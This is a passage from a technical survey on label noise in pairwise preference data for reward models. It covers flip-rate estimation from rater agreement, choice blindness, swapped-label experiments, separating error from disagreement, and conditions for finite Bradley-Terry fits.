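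The realistic choice for training is therefore between plain Bradley-Terry and Bradley-Terry with flips. Christiano and colleagues argued for including flips because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. The plain model can explain a wrong label on an easy pair only by shrinking the gap. At a gap of 10, one contrary label adds 10 to the loss under plain Bradley-Terry but only about 3 with a flip rate of 5%. But close pairs provide little information about $\eta$, so a fitted value may be unreliable and an assumed one may be wrong. *Impact of Preference Noise* is somewhat reassuring because it found that three types of noise did similar harm at equal rates, but it compared the final performance of the trained models, not whether the estimated gaps were correct.

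Sometimes none of the four models fits. In all four, when $\eta$ is below one half, the probability of choosing $y$ never falls as the gap grows. So if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Chawla and colleagues tested this requirement on seven open-weight language models making repeated choices about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, and rejected it in nearly all cases. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but chose the old woman over the athlete by a wide margin. Changing $\alpha$ or $\eta$ cannot produce such a cycle.

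Their alternative is a mixture of several orderings, each with its own lapse rate. The fit for human answers to the same dilemmas also used more than two orderings. Mixtures can be hard to distinguish from label noise. If a fifth of the raters have exactly the opposite preferences to the rest, the pooled labels favour $y$ with probability $0.8\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.2\,\sigma(-\Delta)$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a flip rate of 0.2, so an analyst who fits that model will mistake the minority's preferences for labelling errors.

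## Measuring the noise and separating error from disagreement

The simplest way to measure label noise is to ask the same question twice. An analyst draws a random sample of pairs from the dataset, has two raters label each pair without seeing the other's answer, and computes the agreement rate $A$, the share of pairs on which the two labels match. If each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, two labels match when both are right or both are wrong:

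$$A = (1-\eta)^2 + \eta^2 = 1 - 2\eta(1-\eta).$$

Solving for the flip rate gives

$$\eta = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

With 73% agreement, $2A-1$ is 0.46, its square root is 0.68, and $\eta$ is about 0.16. With 63% agreement, $\eta$ is about 0.25. The disagreement rate $1-A$ is larger than the flip rate because either of the two labels can be wrong. At 73% agreement, the raters disagree on 27% of pairs, but only about 16% of labels are wrong. The equation also has a second solution, $\eta \approx 0.84$, which, as before, only outside knowledge can rule out.

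Many papers report kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance. If each rater picks each side half the time, as random shuffling of the responses ensures, then $\kappa = 2A-1 = (1-2\eta)^2$. Kappa is therefore the square of $1-2\eta$, the factor by which flips shrink the signal.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of $\eta$. If agreement is 73% on 200 pairs, the 95% interval for $\eta$ runs from 0.12 to 0.21. With the same agreement on 1,000 pairs, it runs from 0.14 to 0.18.

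### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the two raters' errors are independent, but raters who share a blind spot agree on the wrong label. Suppose one pair in ten contains a confident false claim that fools every rater, and they label every other pair correctly. The raters then always agree, so the formula gives $\eta = 0$ even though a tenth of the labels are wrong. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes pairs that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, and warns that subtle misalignment falls in the second group.

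The formula also assumes that raters err equally often. If their flip rates are $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, then $2A-1 = (1-2\eta_1)(1-2\eta_2)$, so a perfect rater paired with one who errs 27% of the time also produces 73% agreement. Three raters who label the same pairs are enough to tell them apart:

$$(1-2\eta_1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}.$$

For example, if raters 1 and 2 agree on 86% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 68%, and 2 and 3 on 66%, the flip rates are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30.

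The chance $e$ that a label contradicts the true order varies across pairs as well as raters, and is higher when the gap is small. The formula's estimate then lies between the flip rate $\eta$ of the Bradley-Terry model with flips and the average of $e$. It can be higher than the flip rate. Raters who follow Bradley-Terry without any flips agree on only 61% of pairs with a gap of 1, so the formula gives 0.27 even though the flip rate is zero. The estimate can also be lower than the average of $e$. If half the pairs are obvious and half are near-ties that raters label at random, agreement is 75% and the formula gives 0.15, although about 25% of labels contradict the true order.

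Collecting four labels per pair helps detect this second problem. Under a constant error rate that gives 75% agreement, 9% of pairs split two against two, compared with 19% in the half-obvious mixture.

A dataset with one label per pair has no $A$ to put into the formula. Suppose it holds 10,000 pairs, with the two responses in each pair shuffled. Whether every label is correct or an unknown quarter are wrong, about half the labels will favour the first response, so the labels look the same in both cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about individual raters, that one answer cannot show whether it reflects a preference. An analyst with single labels must assume something that links different pairs, such as that reward gaps add up.

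### Agreement in real datasets

Published agreement rates for preference data are mostly between 55% and 80%. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), annotators using a rubric agreed on about 80% of legal answer pairs in a double-blind check. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected three expert labels on each of 5,651 comparisons, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response in 68% of them.

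*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset. Wu also found that 50 online participants matched the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time. Liang and colleagues found 57% to 76% agreement among humans, language models and the existing labels on Reddit summaries.

| Data | Whose labels | Agreement A | η from the formula |
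|---|---|---|---|
| Legal answers | Annotators, double-blind | about 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Research reports | Two experts | 0.714 | 0.17 |
| Replies that may use personal memories | The same person twice | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| HH-RLHF | Researchers and annotators | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| HH-RLHF, test pairs | Online participants and existing labels | 0.561 | 0.33 |
| Reddit summaries | Humans, language models and existing labels | 0.57 to 0.76 | 0.31 to 0.14 |

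The legal check covered only 5% of 1,331 pairs, or about 67, so flip rates from 0.05 to 0.18 are compatible with it.

Some of these papers convert agreement into noise differently. Liang and colleagues interpret their agreement range as 25% to 45% noise, which is close to the disagreement rate $1-A$. Wu infers 10% to 15% noise in HH-RLHF from the 63% agreement rate, but two raters who each err 15% of the time would agree on about 75% of pairs. If the researchers never erred, the annotators' flip rate would be 37%.

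The report-writing study treats its 71.4% rater agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. Under the equal-error model, that bound is too low. Two raters who each err 17% of the time agree with each other 71% of the time, but a model that always found the true order would match a single rater's label 83% of the time. The study's own model scored 65.7%, so it may have more room to improve than the 71.4% bound implies.

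Agreement varies with the subject and the size of the difference between the responses. The experts' kappa was 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts, which correspond to flip rates of about 0.15 and 0.20. The people who repeated their own comparisons chose the same response 74% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 59% if they had called it "slightly better". The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern, which a single flip rate does not show.

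Ties complicate the calculation. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of machine-generated research ideas, human annotators gave the same answer 44% of the time and answers that did not directly contradict each other 90% of the time. The formula has no solution for 44%, and at 90% it gives a flip rate of 0.05. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six annotators judged 120 answer pairs. Among the five annotators the study kept, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a decisive answer, and agreement was good where both annotators picked a side. An analyst should therefore count matching choices, opposite choices and ties separately, and apply the formula only to pairs on which both raters chose a side.

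### The estimate that 39% of HH-RLHF is suspect

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) estimated noise without collecting second labels by running Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors, on five datasets. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the samples in HH-RLHF (125,334 of 321,600).

This does not mean that 39% of pairs are mislabelled. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the number of samples, so each sample appears to be one response with its prompt. Cleanlab compares a sample's label with the predictions of a classifier trained on other samples, and flags the sample if the classifier confidently favours a different label. A flag can result from an error in either the label or the classifier's prediction.

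A classifier that evaluates one response at a time can mistake correct comparison labels for errors. Suppose annotators compare an excellent response with a good one, and a poor response with an awful one. They correctly label the good response "rejected" and the poor one "chosen". The classifier will predict the opposite labels for these two responses, so it could flag both as errors.

The results for the other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 48% of samples in SHP, where the labels also come from comparisons, though of Reddit comments. It flagged only 1.4% to 6.1% of samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, where Pan and colleagues used ratings of individual responses. The flagged 39% is more useful as a set of samples to inspect than as a value for $\eta$.

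### Choice blindness

People often fail to notice when someone replaces their choice with the opposite one, which psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

Wu repeated the experiment with preference labelling. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some choices, Wu showed them one response on a new page, under a heading saying they had selected it as the better one, and asked them why. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the response they had rejected. It left out the A or B label and the other response.

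Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. In one trial, a participant had chosen an accurate account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then swapped in the rejected response, which describes Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Some participants kept their original preference even when they did not detect the swap. In 21% of all swap trials, the participant's reason matched the response on the page. In another 35%, it matched the response they had originally chosen, and in a similar share it was too vague to match to either. Nine people who had objected to none of their swaps later described the manipulation in a questionnaire.

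The 91% non-detection rate measures how often participants missed a swap made after they had recorded their choices. It is not a flip rate, because the experiment did not test whether they would choose the same way again. It does show that asking annotators to review or justify their labels is a weak safeguard, at least when they see only the selected response, because someone who clicked the wrong button would probably not notice.

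Language models cannot simply replace these annotators. Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the response they had actually rejected. Nine nearly always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. When Wu correctly stated the model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time, so answers collected after such urging are not independent repeats.

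### Reward models trained on swapped labels

In a separate experiment, Wu trained Bradley-Terry reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Each trained for one pass over the data, with several random seeds, and the 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model gives the chosen response the higher reward, barely changed at first. The reward margin, the average of the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, fell much faster. It halved at a swap rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

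The flip formula explains most of this difference, because flipping labels at a rate below one half shrinks the gaps but doesn't change the order. The last column of this table shows the formula's result for a pair on which 90% of unswapped labels agree.

| Labels swapped | Measured fall in DeBERTa's accuracy | Gap predicted for the 90% pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 2.20 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 1.52 |
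| 20% | 2.5 points | 1.05 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 0.66 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 0 |

Under the formula, a swap rate of 19% halves a gap of 2.20, and a rate of 25% halves a very small gap. DeBERTa's 16% is roughly as expected for a mixture of fairly large gaps. Gemma's 33% is higher than the formula gives for any gap, so it must partly reflect how that model trained.

A model trained on noisier labels should predict probabilities closer to one half, so a smaller margin is not in itself a fault. Halving every reward gap doesn't change which response has the highest reward, but it does change RLHF, because it has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling the KL coefficient $\beta$.

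With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ordered 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained without swaps, although its accuracy fell by less than one point. It must have corrected almost as many pairs as it newly got wrong. With 30% swapped, it ordered 20% of pairs differently.

To measure the effect on outputs, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selected the response each reward model scored highest, and scored the selected responses with the model trained on unswapped labels. Responses selected by that model scored 0.335 higher than a random pick, while those selected by the model trained with 50% swapped labels scored about the same as a random pick. The highest score from every reward model rose as the number of candidates grew, including for the model trained on pure noise, whose rewards correlated with response length.

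Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is hard to reconcile with the Bradley-Terry model, under which swapping a close pair should do the least harm, because it changes a preference of 52% to 48%, whereas swapping a clear pair changes 95% to 5%. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs are the most damaging, but the finding needs replication before anyone designs a labelling scheme around it.

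### What held-out accuracy can diagnose

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out labels that contain the same kind of noise as the training labels. If the model finds the true order on a share $a$ of pairs, and errors in the test labels are independent of the model's mistakes, it matches a share

$$c = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,a$$

of the test labels. An accuracy of 70% could come from a model that is right 70% of the time on perfect labels, or from one that is right 90% of the time on labels with a flip rate of 0.25. Accuracy alone cannot separate the two.

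Held-out accuracy $c$ gives an upper limit on the flip rate $\eta$. Because the model's true accuracy $a$ is at most 1, $c$ is at most $1-\eta$, so if a model matches 70% of held-out labels, the flip rate is at most 0.30. The limit fails if the model has learned the raters' shared mistakes. Held-out accuracy can also rank two models correctly, since $c$ rises with $a$ for any flip rate below one half, although noise shrinks the measured difference between them.

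Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change accuracy, so accuracy is a poor measure of the size of the reward gaps. To check their size, an analyst needs to compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, which again requires repeated labels. Wu found that statistical tests could detect swapped labels even when only 10% were swapped, but the tests needed several trained models or a reference model known to be clean.

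### Asking the same person again

So far we have assumed that each pair has one true order, but people can also disagree, as the two pork judges did. Suppose 70% of people always prefer response A and 30% always prefer response B. Labels from randomly chosen people then look like tosses of a coin that lands on A 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry gap is $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. It depends only on how many people prefer A, so it would be the same whether they strongly or barely prefer it.

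Comparing different people's labels cannot separate error from disagreement. In each of the following populations, A gets 70% of the labels and two people agree 58% of the time.

| Population | Two people agree | One person agrees with their earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 75% prefer A, 25% prefer B, and everyone slips 10% of the time | 0.58 | 0.82 |
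| 70% always pick A and 30% always pick B | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The analyst should therefore have some raters label the same pairs again after a delay. Call the agreement between people $A_b$ and the agreement within one person $A_w$. The formula applied to $A_w$ gives the error rate. If a share $q$ of people prefer A, then

$$\frac{2A_b-1}{2A_w-1} = (2q-1)^2.$$

In the middle row the ratio is $0.16/0.64 = 0.25$, so $q$ is 0.75. Over many pairs, the ratio gives an average of $(2q-1)^2$ when the error rate is the same throughout.

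The 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is how often people agreed with their own earlier choices, so the flip rate of 0.20 doesn't include disagreement between people. If the same flip rate held for HH-RLHF, where two people agree 63% of the time, the ratio would be 0.72. About 92% of people would then be on one side of a typical pair, and individuals' inconsistency would explain most of the disagreement. This is only an illustration, because the tasks differ and the repeated comparisons came from ten people. The study also counted a switch to "about the same" as disagreement, which exaggerates the error.

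If a question is repeated after a few minutes, people may remember their first answer, and after several months their taste may have changed. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares repeated questions with checks against an expert as ways to measure an annotator's quality. It finds that repeated questions can give a more accurate estimate if careful annotators answer consistently, especially on pairs that divide opinion. Even careful annotators often disagree with the expert on such pairs.

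### How much disagreement is error?

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and as signal when it comes from the nature of the task. Clearer instructions can remove the noise but should not remove the signal.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the causes of disagreement in two datasets with individual labels. MultiPref has four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of 12,000. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators preferred opposite responses, and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each.

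| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste and should not be treated as noise. The table gives a good reason to expect differences of taste, but it does not measure how often annotators mislabel a pair. Its "errors" are mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, which some annotators notice and others miss. The researchers also did not ask annotators to label the same pair again. Someone with no firm view on length could easily prefer the short answer one day and the long one another day.

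They also trained Bradley-Terry reward models, some on the majority label for each pair and others on every individual label. The models predicted similar reward gaps for pairs that divided annotators and pairs that did not. Using small gaps to identify strongly divisive pairs gave scores between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance. Training on the majority label discards information about how much annotators disagreed, because a 70–30 pair gets the same label as a unanimous one. Training on every label keeps this information, but the reward model still has to predict the split for pairs it has not seen.

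An alternative model gives each response a mean reward and a variance. It predicted preferences as accurately as the Bradley-Terry model and scored 0.62 and 0.58 at finding divisive pairs, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to replace repeated labels.

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether some answers express a preference at all. They describe four kinds of answer:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but has to answer.
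- A constructed preference forms on the spot and depends on what the question brings to mind.
- A measurement artefact comes from a confusing task or a rater who did not read the responses.
- A genuine preference is stable and survives rewording.

The evidence comes from PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people rate responses or prompts from 0 to 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests about sabotaging a nuclear reactor. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

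The researchers classified 44 cases in PRISM where the same person's scores for an identical reply differed by 15 points or more. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes and 32% constructed preferences. These percentages apply only to cases selected for inconsistency, not to PRISM ratings as a whole. Ratings can also drift without affecting comparisons. A person who scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day will still rank the responses in the same order.

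In PluriHarms, people who rated inconsistently also gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Removing them changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency is biased and does not average out. Random answers could also produce some of this pattern. If most prompts deserve high harm scores, someone who answers at random will average closer to 50 and so appear more permissive. In either case, a symmetric flip rate does not describe the error, and adding more raters of the same kind would not remove it.

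Repeating questions to the same rater also doesn't reveal disagreement about what the instruction means. If one rater always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "supportive", each answers consistently. The remedy is a clearer instruction.

### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

A Bradley-Terry fit to mixed or inconsistent labels still returns a reward for every response. Suppose annotators compare a pair with frequency $w$ and choose $y$ with true probability $p$, while the model predicts $s = \sigma(\Delta)$. The pair's contribution to the expected loss is

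$$-w\big[p\log s + (1-p)\log(1-s)\big] = w\big[H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,s)\big].$$

The entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on the model, so minimizing the logistic loss is again equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence, now with a weight for each pair. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that, over all pairs together, the fit is the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average KL divergence from the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it. This is called a KL projection. If the true probabilities follow a Bradley-Terry model, the projection recovers them exactly.

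A Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single reward, so the reward gaps between responses must add up. If the gaps implied by people's choices don't add up, the fitted rewards depend on which pairs people happened to compare. Suppose 70% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 30% rank them C, B, A. Then A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each in 70% of comparisons. A 70% win rate implies a reward gap of 0.847, the log-odds of 70%. No Bradley-Terry model fits all three win rates, because the gap between A and C would have to be both 0.847 and the sum of the other two gaps, 1.69.

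| Pairs that annotators compare | A over B, predicted | B over C, predicted | A over C, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally often | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Only A–B and B–C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Only A–B and A–C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| True share | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The people are the same in every row, and unlimited labels would not bring the rows together.

The projection can reverse the correct order even when the majority is right on every pair. In an example from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C, but raters notice some differences more readily than others. For instance, A might win 60% of comparisons against both B and C, while B wins 88% against C. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by the sum of their win rates. B's sum is $0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28$ and A's is 1.20, so B comes first. If annotators instead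 compare A with B four times as often as the other pairs, A comes first.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on two sets of simulated preferences. The first set followed Bradley-Terry. For the second, they altered the probabilities so that no Bradley-Terry model could fit them, while keeping the same projection. As the number of labels grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned rewards approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points on the second.

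## Checking whether the labels are deterministic and whether a finite fit exists

A Bradley-Terry fit has finite rewards only if some labels limit how large each reward gap can grow. If every label on a pair favours the same response and no other label opposes it indirectly, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, and the gap the software reports depends on when it stopped. An analyst should check for this before fitting. It also helps to know why the labels never conflict, because such labels do not always come from a deterministic preference.

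### Routes to labels without conflict

A preference is deterministic if the true probability of one answer is exactly 1. A dataset is non-contradictory if no pair in it has opposite labels. Neither property implies the other. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes annotators who each label a given pair the same way every time but disagree with each other, so their pooled labels conflict. A dataset can also be non-contradictory when preferences are random, for example if each pair is labeled only once.

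| Route to conflict-free labels | Is the underlying preference deterministic? | Can the labels form a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| One error-free rater with a strict order | Yes | No |
| Inverse temperature α → ∞ | Yes, except on exact ties | Only among ties |
| One label per pair | Unknown | Yes |
| Majority vote on each pair | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Labels computed from a fixed score | Yes, except on exact ties | Only among ties |

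Computed labels are common in research. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, labelled their training pairs with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, instead of human annotators. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, include a simulated dataset whose choices follow a known utility function without noise. A program that checks mathematical answers also produces deterministic labels if it always prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one. Such labels are perfectly repeatable, but they can still be wrong, for example when the score used to compute them consistently overrates long responses.

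Majority voting removes conflict by discarding the minority's labels, and it also reduces errors when raters err independently.

### How little a lack of conflict proves

If the true probability of preferring $y$ is $p$, then $n$ independent labels are unanimous with probability $p^n + (1-p)^n$.

| True preference p | 1 label | 2 labels | 3 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
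| 0.6 | 100% | 52% | 28% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 68% | 52% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 91% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

If the true probability of preferring $y$ is 0.8, five labels all agree about a third of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. Five unanimous labels for $y$ are compatible with a probability as low as 0.55, because $0.55^5$ is about 5%. A hundred unanimous labels are compatible with 0.97.

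Many pairs together give a stronger test. Suppose 1,000 pairs have two independent labels each and no pair conflicts. If the true conflict rate were 0.3%, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no conflicts, so the rate is probably lower. A rate below 0.3% would mean that $p$ is above about 0.998, if $p$ is the same on every pair.

### Four tests, from pairs to models

Most of the tests use a win graph, with one node for each response and an arrow from the winner to the loser for each label. The analyst builds a separate graph for each prompt and asks four questions in this order:

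1. Does any pair have opposite labels? If so, the labels are not all deterministic reports of one order.
2. Does the graph contain a cycle, a route along the arrows that returns to its start? If not, some ordering reproduces every label. Opposite labels on one pair are already a cycle of length two.
3. Is the graph strongly connected, so that the arrows lead from every response to every other? If so, the fit with one free score per response is finite and unique.
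4. Can the model class separate the data, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces every label? This question matters for reward models and policies, which share parameters across prompts.

Having opposite labels for the same pair of responses is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finite fit. Standard graph searches can check for cycles and connectivity in time proportional to the number of responses and labels, which is very little compared with training time.

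### Two items, and Ford's condition

Suppose response A wins $k$ of $n$ comparisons with response B. As before, the fitted gap is the log-odds of the observed win rate:

$$\hat\Delta = \log\frac{k}{n-k}.$$

Eight wins in ten comparisons give an estimated gap of 1.39, and 99 wins in 100 give 4.60. When one item wins every comparison ($k = n$), the derivative of the log-likelihood is $n(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. This is positive at every finite gap, so the log-likelihood has no maximum, and statisticians call the estimate infinite. The estimate is infinite whether the item wins one comparison out of one or a thousand out of a thousand.

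L. R. Ford Jr. showed in 1957 that, with one free score per item, a finite maximum likelihood estimate exists, and is unique up to an added constant, exactly when the win graph is strongly connected. Equivalently, the items cannot be split into two groups so that one group won every comparison between them (Butler and Whelan, 2000, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*). Work on fitting algorithms still starts from this condition, including *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026).

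Suppose one group won every comparison against the rest. Adding a positive constant $c$ to the score of everyone in that group widens every gap between the groups and leaves the gaps within each group unchanged, so the likelihood keeps rising as $c$ grows. If the two groups were never compared, adding $c$ doesn't change the likelihood, and the gap between them can take any value.

Suppose the graph is strongly connected and the scores spread out without limit. Then a widening gap must separate a top group of items from a bottom group. Because the graph is strongly connected, some item in the bottom group has beaten one in the top group, and the probability of that label falls towards zero. The likelihood also falls towards zero, so the maximum must lie at finite scores. Once one score is fixed, the log-likelihood is strictly concave, so there is only one maximum.

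The condition often fails in small or lopsided datasets. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, uses the 2008 American football season as an example. The Detroit Lions lost every game that season, so their score has no finite estimate, however many games the other 31 teams play.

Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, give a condition that an analyst can check before collecting labels. It depends on how well the planned comparisons connect the items and on how large the true gaps are. For 100 responses with every pair labelled once, the condition holds if no gap exceeds about 2.2, and the chance that no finite estimate exists is then at most 20%. That bound is loose, because a response that wins each comparison with probability 0.1 would lose all 99 only about 3 times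 in 100,000.

### Complete separation, quasi-complete separation and overlap

Logistic regression has three standard cases, which Butler and Whelan translate into win graphs:

- Complete separation means that some scores put the winner strictly ahead in every comparison. The graph has no cycle, and the likelihood approaches 1 as the scores grow.
- Quasi-complete separation means that some scores never put a loser ahead, and put the winner strictly ahead in some comparisons but only level in others. Some gaps are infinite and others are finite.
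- Overlap means that any scores other than all-equal ones put a loser ahead somewhere. The graph is strongly connected, and every gap is finite.

Whether a finite fit exists can depend on which pair of responses gets a contrary label. For example, a dataset of three responses might start with one label each for A over B, B over C, and A over C.

| Labels | Case | Gap A−B | Gap B−C |
|---|---|---|---|
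| The original three | Complete separation | infinite | infinite |
| Add B over A | Quasi-complete separation | 0 | infinite |
| Add C over B | Quasi-complete separation | infinite | 0 |
| Add C over A | Overlap | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Adding "B over A" gives A and B equal scores, but C has still never won, so its score falls without limit. Adding "C over A" instead links the bottom of the order back to the top, which makes every gap finite. The gap between A and B falls from infinity to 0.42, even though the only label comparing them still favours A. At the new optimum, the model predicts that A beats B with probability 0.60 and C with probability 0.70. A's expected number of wins is then $0.60 + 2 \times 0.70 = 2$, which equals its actual number of wins.

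Butler and Whelan's procedure shows which fitted probabilities are reliable even when the whole fit is not finite. If chains of wins lead both from A to B and from B to A, the gap between their fitted scores is finite. If they lead only from A to B, the fitted probability that A beats B is 1. If no chain leads in either direction, the data do not determine the probability. For example, if A has beaten both B and C but nobody has compared B with C, any gap between B and C fits equally well. Butler and Whelan recommend running this check before any iterative fitting, because when a routine reaches its iteration limit, the usual reason is that the estimate does not exist.

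Missing comparisons are a practical problem for public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes, and it retires older models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows in simulations that the fitted ranking can differ from the true one when retirement leaves the comparison graph sparse or disconnected. If two groups of models have never been compared with each other, more votes within each group will not determine how the groups rank against each other. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, suggest analysing such groups separately.

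### Finite fits that rest on very few labels

A dataset can pass Ford's test and still give an untrustworthy estimate. Repeating each of the three original labels a hundred times and adding a single label for C over A makes the graph strongly connected, and the two adjacent gaps are then estimated at 4.6 each. Without the extra label they would be infinite, so the scale of all the rewards depends on one label that may be a mistake.

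Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example in which one pair is compared much less often than another. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the best response with one of the others 1,000 times and with the remaining one only once. That single label is correct with probability 0.73, in which case the fit scores the best response infinitely higher than the rarely compared one. With probability 0.27 the label is wrong, and the fit scores the rarely compared response infinitely higher than the best one. A policy trained on those scores with little or no KL penalty would then choose the wrong response, despite 1,000 informative labels on the other pair.

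A common repair is to add a small number $\varepsilon$ of imaginary wins to both sides. Yan adds them only to pairs that have been compared, and proves that the fit is then finite and unique exactly when the comparisons connect all the items. In one example, item 1 has beaten item 4 once and no other label opposes that result, so their gap becomes $\log\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 6.9 at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 0.41 at $\varepsilon = 2$. The analyst's choice of $\varepsilon$ therefore sets the size of the gap, although the ranking of the four items is the same at every $\varepsilon$ that Yan tried. With an older version that also adds imaginary wins to pairs nobody compared, changing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.5 in the same example reverses the order of two items.

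Adding label flips to the model makes infinite gaps more common. With a fixed flip rate $\eta$ below one half, the fitted gap between two items is finite only if the win fraction $k/n$ lies strictly between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, which is why no finite gap fitted nine wins in ten at $\eta = 0.1$. Ford's condition therefore guarantees a finite fit for the plain Bradley-Terry model, but not for a model that includes flips.

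### A deterministic cycle fits no reward

Suppose people always choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. To match these choices, a reward function would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. No pair has opposite labels, and the graph is strongly connected, so Ford's condition guarantees a finite fit. By symmetry all three rewards are equal, and the model assigns probability 0.5 to choices that people make every time. Repeating each comparison a thousand times doesn't change the fitted rewards. A reader who saw only those rewards would conclude that people were indifferent.

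Majority voting can produce cycles even when every rater is consistent. Suppose three raters rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. If three raters pick their rankings of three responses at random, it happens 1 time in 18.

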